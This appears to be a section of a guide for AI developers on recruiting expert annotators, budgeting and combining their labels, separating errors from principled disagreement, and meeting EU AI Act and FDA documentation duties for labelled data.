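The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies might have agreed closely if they had shared one outlook, and their scores would then have looked more reliable. A developer should therefore list the main schools of thought in the field and recruit from each. Three experts per school is a sensible minimum, because with only one, the school's standard can't be separated from that person's strictness. Fees will rise and agreement will fall, so the labels will look worse to anyone who judges quality by kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. There is little direct evidence that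 a mixed panel of experts produces a better model, but labels from a uniform panel can't show where other schools would disagree.

The instructions should specify which kind of label the experts are giving and include the rule if there is one. Each point on a scale should describe a single quality, unlike the 2 on the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. Experts also need a way to flag items that don't contain enough information to label, and a box for a one-line reason.

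A pilot of about 50 items will expose most of the unclear wording. If the experts then discuss their answers, the developer should keep their original labels, because people may defer to a confident colleague.

Developers increasingly ask people to check a machine's labels instead of writing their own. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, warns that workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. Having experts answer before they see the suggestion avoids this, but loses much of the time saved. The review also describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. Specialists usually have less to fear, but basing their pay on agreement with the majority would still be unwise.

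### Spend 3,000 labels

Suppose the developer can pay six experts, three from each of two schools, to give 500 yes-or-no labels each. The developer could have 3,000 items labelled once or 1,000 items labelled three times.

| | 3,000 items once | 1,000 items three times |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases for the model to learn from | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels, if each answer has a 10% chance of a random error | About 300 (10%) | About 28 (2.8%) after a majority vote |
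| Shows which experts are stricter overall | Yes, if items go to experts at random | Yes |
| Shows which items experts dispute | No | Yes |
| Shows whether an expert would give the same answer again | No | No |

Even when only one expert labels each item, a developer can detect differences in the experts' standards. If one expert approves 50% of 500 random items and another approves 60% of a different random 500, they probably have different standards, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points. But the developer can't tell which items they would disagree about.

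For training, one label per case is often a better use of the budget than three. The same number of labels covers three times as many cases, and random errors tend to cancel out across them.

Triple labels are better for testing. A model that is right 95% of the time would score only 86% against single labels, because wrong labels would count some of its correct answers as errors. It would score about 92.5% against the majority of three labels.

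Those figures assume that errors are random. If an item divides the two schools, the majority label depends on which school happened to supply two of the three experts.

A mixed plan costs the same and answers more questions:

| Part of the plan | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per item | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| All six experts on the same items | 150 | 900 |
| All six again, some weeks later | 50 of those 150 | 300 |

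The developer gives up about a third of the 3,000 different items, but can measure disagreement between experts, between schools, and between an expert's first and repeated answers. The repeated items should come in a new order and without the earlier answers. Some experts will remember what they wrote and look more consistent than they are, so a longer gap before the repeat is better.

The developer can also use the 150 shared items to test the model against experts absent from training. The developer trains on the single labels of four experts, leaving out one from each school, and then scores the model on the shared items twice, once against those four experts' labels and once against the absent pair's. If the model does much worse against the absent pair, it has probably learned habits particular to the four. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar crowd workers' questions showed that this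 can happen. Repeating the test with each pair left out in turn requires no more labels. With only 150 items, though, each score has a margin of error of around 6 points.

### Separate errors from principled differences

Repeated items allow a simple calculation. Let D₁₂ be the share of items on which two experts disagree, and let D₁ and D₂ be the shares on which each changes their own answer. Then:

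excess disagreement = D₁₂ − (D₁ + D₂) / 2

Two experts who apply the same standard and are equally unsure about each item would disagree with each other as often as with themselves, so the excess would be zero. More generally, if p₁ and p₂ are the experts' chances of saying yes to an item, the excess is the average of (p₁ − p₂)² over the items. This assumes that an expert's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

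Suppose the six experts change their own answers on 10% of repeated items, while pairs from the same school disagree on 14% of items and pairs from different schools on 30%. Slips and uncertainty would explain 10 points of each disagreement rate. The remaining 4 points within schools would reflect personal standards, and the remaining 20 between schools would mostly reflect different outlooks.

Chew and colleagues propose a fuller version of this analysis, which estimates how much of the variation comes from items, individuals and particular pairs of people. They advise spending money on clearer items and instructions if items dominate, and collecting more information about the annotators and preserving their disagreement if people do. When the four annotators in their test judged one another's labels, differences in strictness had a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale, differences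 between items 0.97, and the tendency of particular pairs to agree 0.48. The first two figures are so close that the data look more like a mixture, though Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects people.

Statistics can't say whether a consistent difference is defensible. For a single disputed label, a developer could apply this rule:

1. If a record, a measurement or the written instructions settle the question, the label that contradicts them is an error. Correct it.
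2. If nothing settles it, ask the expert again some weeks later. A changed answer suggests a slip or real uncertainty, so collect more labels for that item.
3. If the expert gives the same answer, show the reason to experts from more than one school. If they consider it defensible, even though they would answer differently, it's a principled difference. Keep the label and record the dispute.
4. If nobody from any school can defend the reason, the expert has probably misunderstood the task. Explain it again and have the expert relabel similar items.

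For example, a mistyped temperature is an error. If two doctors use different cut-offs for a low temperature and each can explain their choice, the difference is principled, unless the hospital has set a cut-off.

This advice has a weakness, because a wrong label would pass the third step if all the schools in a profession shared the mistake, as psychiatrists once did in classing homosexuality as a mental disorder. Patients' reports, measured outcomes and critics from outside the profession offer some protection against such mistakes.

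### Combine the labels

Suppose ten psychiatrists score a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5. Eight give it a 4, and two give it a 2 because it never mentions that the user is talking to an AI. The developer could use these scores in at least seven ways.

| Method | What the model learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | The two dissenters vanish |
| Averaging | 3.6 | Can match a rule that nobody holds |
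| Senior expert decides | 4 or 2 | Gives one person's standard to the whole model |
| Keep all labels | Eight 4s and two 2s | Items with more labels count for more |
| Soft label | 80% chance of a 4, 20% of a 2 | Looks the same as ten unsure experts |
| Annotator-specific models | A separate score for each psychiatrist | Little data per person |
| Jury learning | Scores from a panel that the developer specifies | Needs many annotators of each kind |

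Majority voting works well when a question has one right answer and labelers' mistakes are random. Averaging suits scales on which a middle score makes sense, which it did not on the boundaries scale.

Keeping all labels is nearly the same as using a soft label, because the standard training loss averages over the labels. The results differ mainly when some items have more labels than others. Evidence favours these methods over majority voting for predicting how people will disagree. For reducing a chatbot's toxicity, however, plain averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating.

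Letting a senior expert settle disputes is quick, but one reviewer may leave many errors in place. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), Manzini, Perali and colleagues tracked 74,128 labels of building damage after disasters as they were checked by a single reviewer and then by a committee. The committee still changed 6.9% of the labels for drone images, 14.1% for those from crewed aircraft and 20.9% for those from satellites, which were the least sharp. Most of the original annotators were school students, so experts would presumably leave fewer errors. The committee could also be wrong. Manzini and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 25 annotators in which majority voting did better than review by an independent expert.

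They recommend using committees instead of lone reviewers and concentrating review on the lower-resolution pictures. A developer with expert labels could apply the same idea by sending the committee only the items on which the experts disagree. The developer should keep the original labels alongside the committee's decisions.

### Model each annotator, or choose a jury

A developer can also train the model to predict what each expert would say. This requires a fair number of labels from each person, as Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. Four annotators labelled sentence pairs and explained their answers. Given a single label and explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given an average of 50, it was right 96.4% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from writing style, such as one annotator's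 longer explanations, so it doesn't mean that the four annotators' standards were that distinct.

Chen and colleagues trained a small add-on to a language model for each annotator. These add-ons imitated the annotators better than prompts containing examples or a description of the annotator. Further training helped when it taught the model to prefer the target annotator's answer to another annotator's answer on the same item. This training treated the other answer as less typical of the target annotator rather than as wrong, so it suits experts who disagree for good reasons.

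Models of individual annotators are of little use for predicting how people outside the training data would label something. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) therefore groups labels by the values behind them. One version sorts the annotators' written reasons into clusters, so the same annotator can fall into a safety group on one reply and a different group on the next. Training then encourages reliable predictions for each group, so that when the model gives a 70% chance that people in a group will call a reply harmful, about 70% of them do. In tests on toxicity, moral reasoning and chatbot preferences, Parappan and Henao report that their method predicted better and preserved minority views better than earlier methods. They did not test it on clinical or legal labels. Developers still have to decide which group's prediction to act on.

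Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that decision explicit. The model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance six members from each of two schools, and the software selects annotators who fit and combines their predicted labels. In the example of the ten psychiatrists, a jury that reflects the whole group would give the reply an average of 3.6, while one with equal numbers from each side would give it a 3. If the developer accepts replies that score at least 3.5, this reply would pass with the first jury and fail with the second.

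When Gordon's team asked practitioners to choose juries for online comments, their choices changed 14% of the verdicts. Those juries were drawn from a dataset with thousands of annotators. With three psychiatrists, or even ten, the same few people would keep appearing on the juries, and the developer might as well read their answers directly.

It makes sense to store every original label, whichever method the developer picks. Storage costs almost nothing, and the developer can't recover the individual votes from a majority result.

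### Decide whether to drop annotators

The evidence on dropping annotators is mixed because low agreement has more than one cause. Some experts are clearly less accurate than others, but filtering can also discard genuine differences of opinion. In a Glasgow study, excluding doctors whose grades were hard for a model to learn seemed to help, though the scoring may have favoured this approach.

Suppose two doctors each agree with the majority on 70% of patients. When shown the same cases again, one changes 25% of their answers and the other changes 4%. A filter based on agreement with the majority treats them alike, but only the first seems careless or unsure. The second applies a consistent standard that differs from the majority's, and that standard may be the most useful information in the dataset.

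A developer should therefore drop an expert's labels only for reasons that don't depend on agreement with colleagues, such as failing questions with checkable answers or changing answers much more often than others do on the same items. It's also worth training the model with and without the dropped labels. If the results differ greatly, the developer needs a better reason for dropping them than a tidier dataset.

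### Check the trained model

Good labels don't guarantee that the model learned what the developer intended. The most informative check is to swap the label source, as in the imagined test of the two hospitals' labels. The developer trains several models on each source's labels and compares their answers to new items.

For example, models trained on different schools' labels might disagree on 12% of new items, while repeat runs on the same school's labels disagree on 5%. The label source then accounts for roughly 7 percentage points of the disagreement. The developer can read the disputed items and decide which answer the product should give. In the mixed plan, the 150 shared items suit this comparison best, though they make a small training set. For a large language model, training small add-ons, as Chen and colleagues did, would keep the cost down.

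Language models also need testing on subjects unrelated to the labels. A model trained on psychiatrists' ratings could answer a few hundred questions about politics, money, health and risk, some written in the style of the expert material, before and after training. A control model trained on neutral material in the same format shows how much of any shift in the answers comes from format alone. The balanced answers served this purpose in the economics experiment.

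Nobody knows how often ordinary expert labels cause such shifts, but the check is cheap compared with hiring the experts.

### Keep records and get licences

For each label, the developer should record:

- a code for the expert, with their training, experience and school of thought
- the date and the version of the instructions
- the original answer and reason, before any discussion
- whether the expert saw an AI's suggestion
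- how the developer combined the labels, and who approved the method

Chew and colleagues recommend repeated judgements, shared items and records about annotators, and expect the extra cost to be modest. The benefit often comes years later, when a profession's views change and a developer who recorded when each label was made can find and remove the outdated ones. Records about annotators are also personal data, so the list that links codes to names belongs in a separate, secure place.

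Permission to use expert labels matters as much as their quality. A contract with experts should specify who owns the labels and written reasons, and whether the developer may publish them. For material from a publisher, the licence should explicitly cover AI training, especially if the product will compete with the publisher's, as ROSS's did. A dataset that anyone can download may still have a licence that forbids commercial use.

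### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, the most specific law on labelling, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of these systems must have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation, labelling and aggregation. These practices must also cover assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to the first step above. Developers must look for and take steps to prevent biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

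None of this binds developers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and emergency patient triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product safety laws already give equal protection, and it can relax the AI Act's duties there. A company that makes software for reading knee X-rays therefore can't yet be sure exactly what it will have to do.

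Article 10 of the AI Act requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". It doesn't specify how many experts should label an item, or whether a minority's label counts as an error. Official technical standards could fill the gap, but they are late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date.

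Developers of high-risk systems will also have to document their labels. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to cover, where relevant, the origin of the data, how the developer selected it and the labelling procedures. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Comparing labels across racial groups to check for bias, as the knee study did, requires sensitive personal data. The 2026 regulation now allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

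### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks companies how they arrived at the reference standard, meaning the answers they treat as correct. If clinicians supplied those answers, the FDA also asks about their qualifications and how disagreements were handled.

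The guidance still appears to be a draft. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the centre plans to issue a final version. The FDA has put it on its "B-list" of priorities, for documents it will publish if resources allow. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

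Even a final version of the FDA guidance would only be advice. The agency's guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. But a company still has to convince the agency that its device is safe and effective, which is harder if it can't explain where its correct answers came from.
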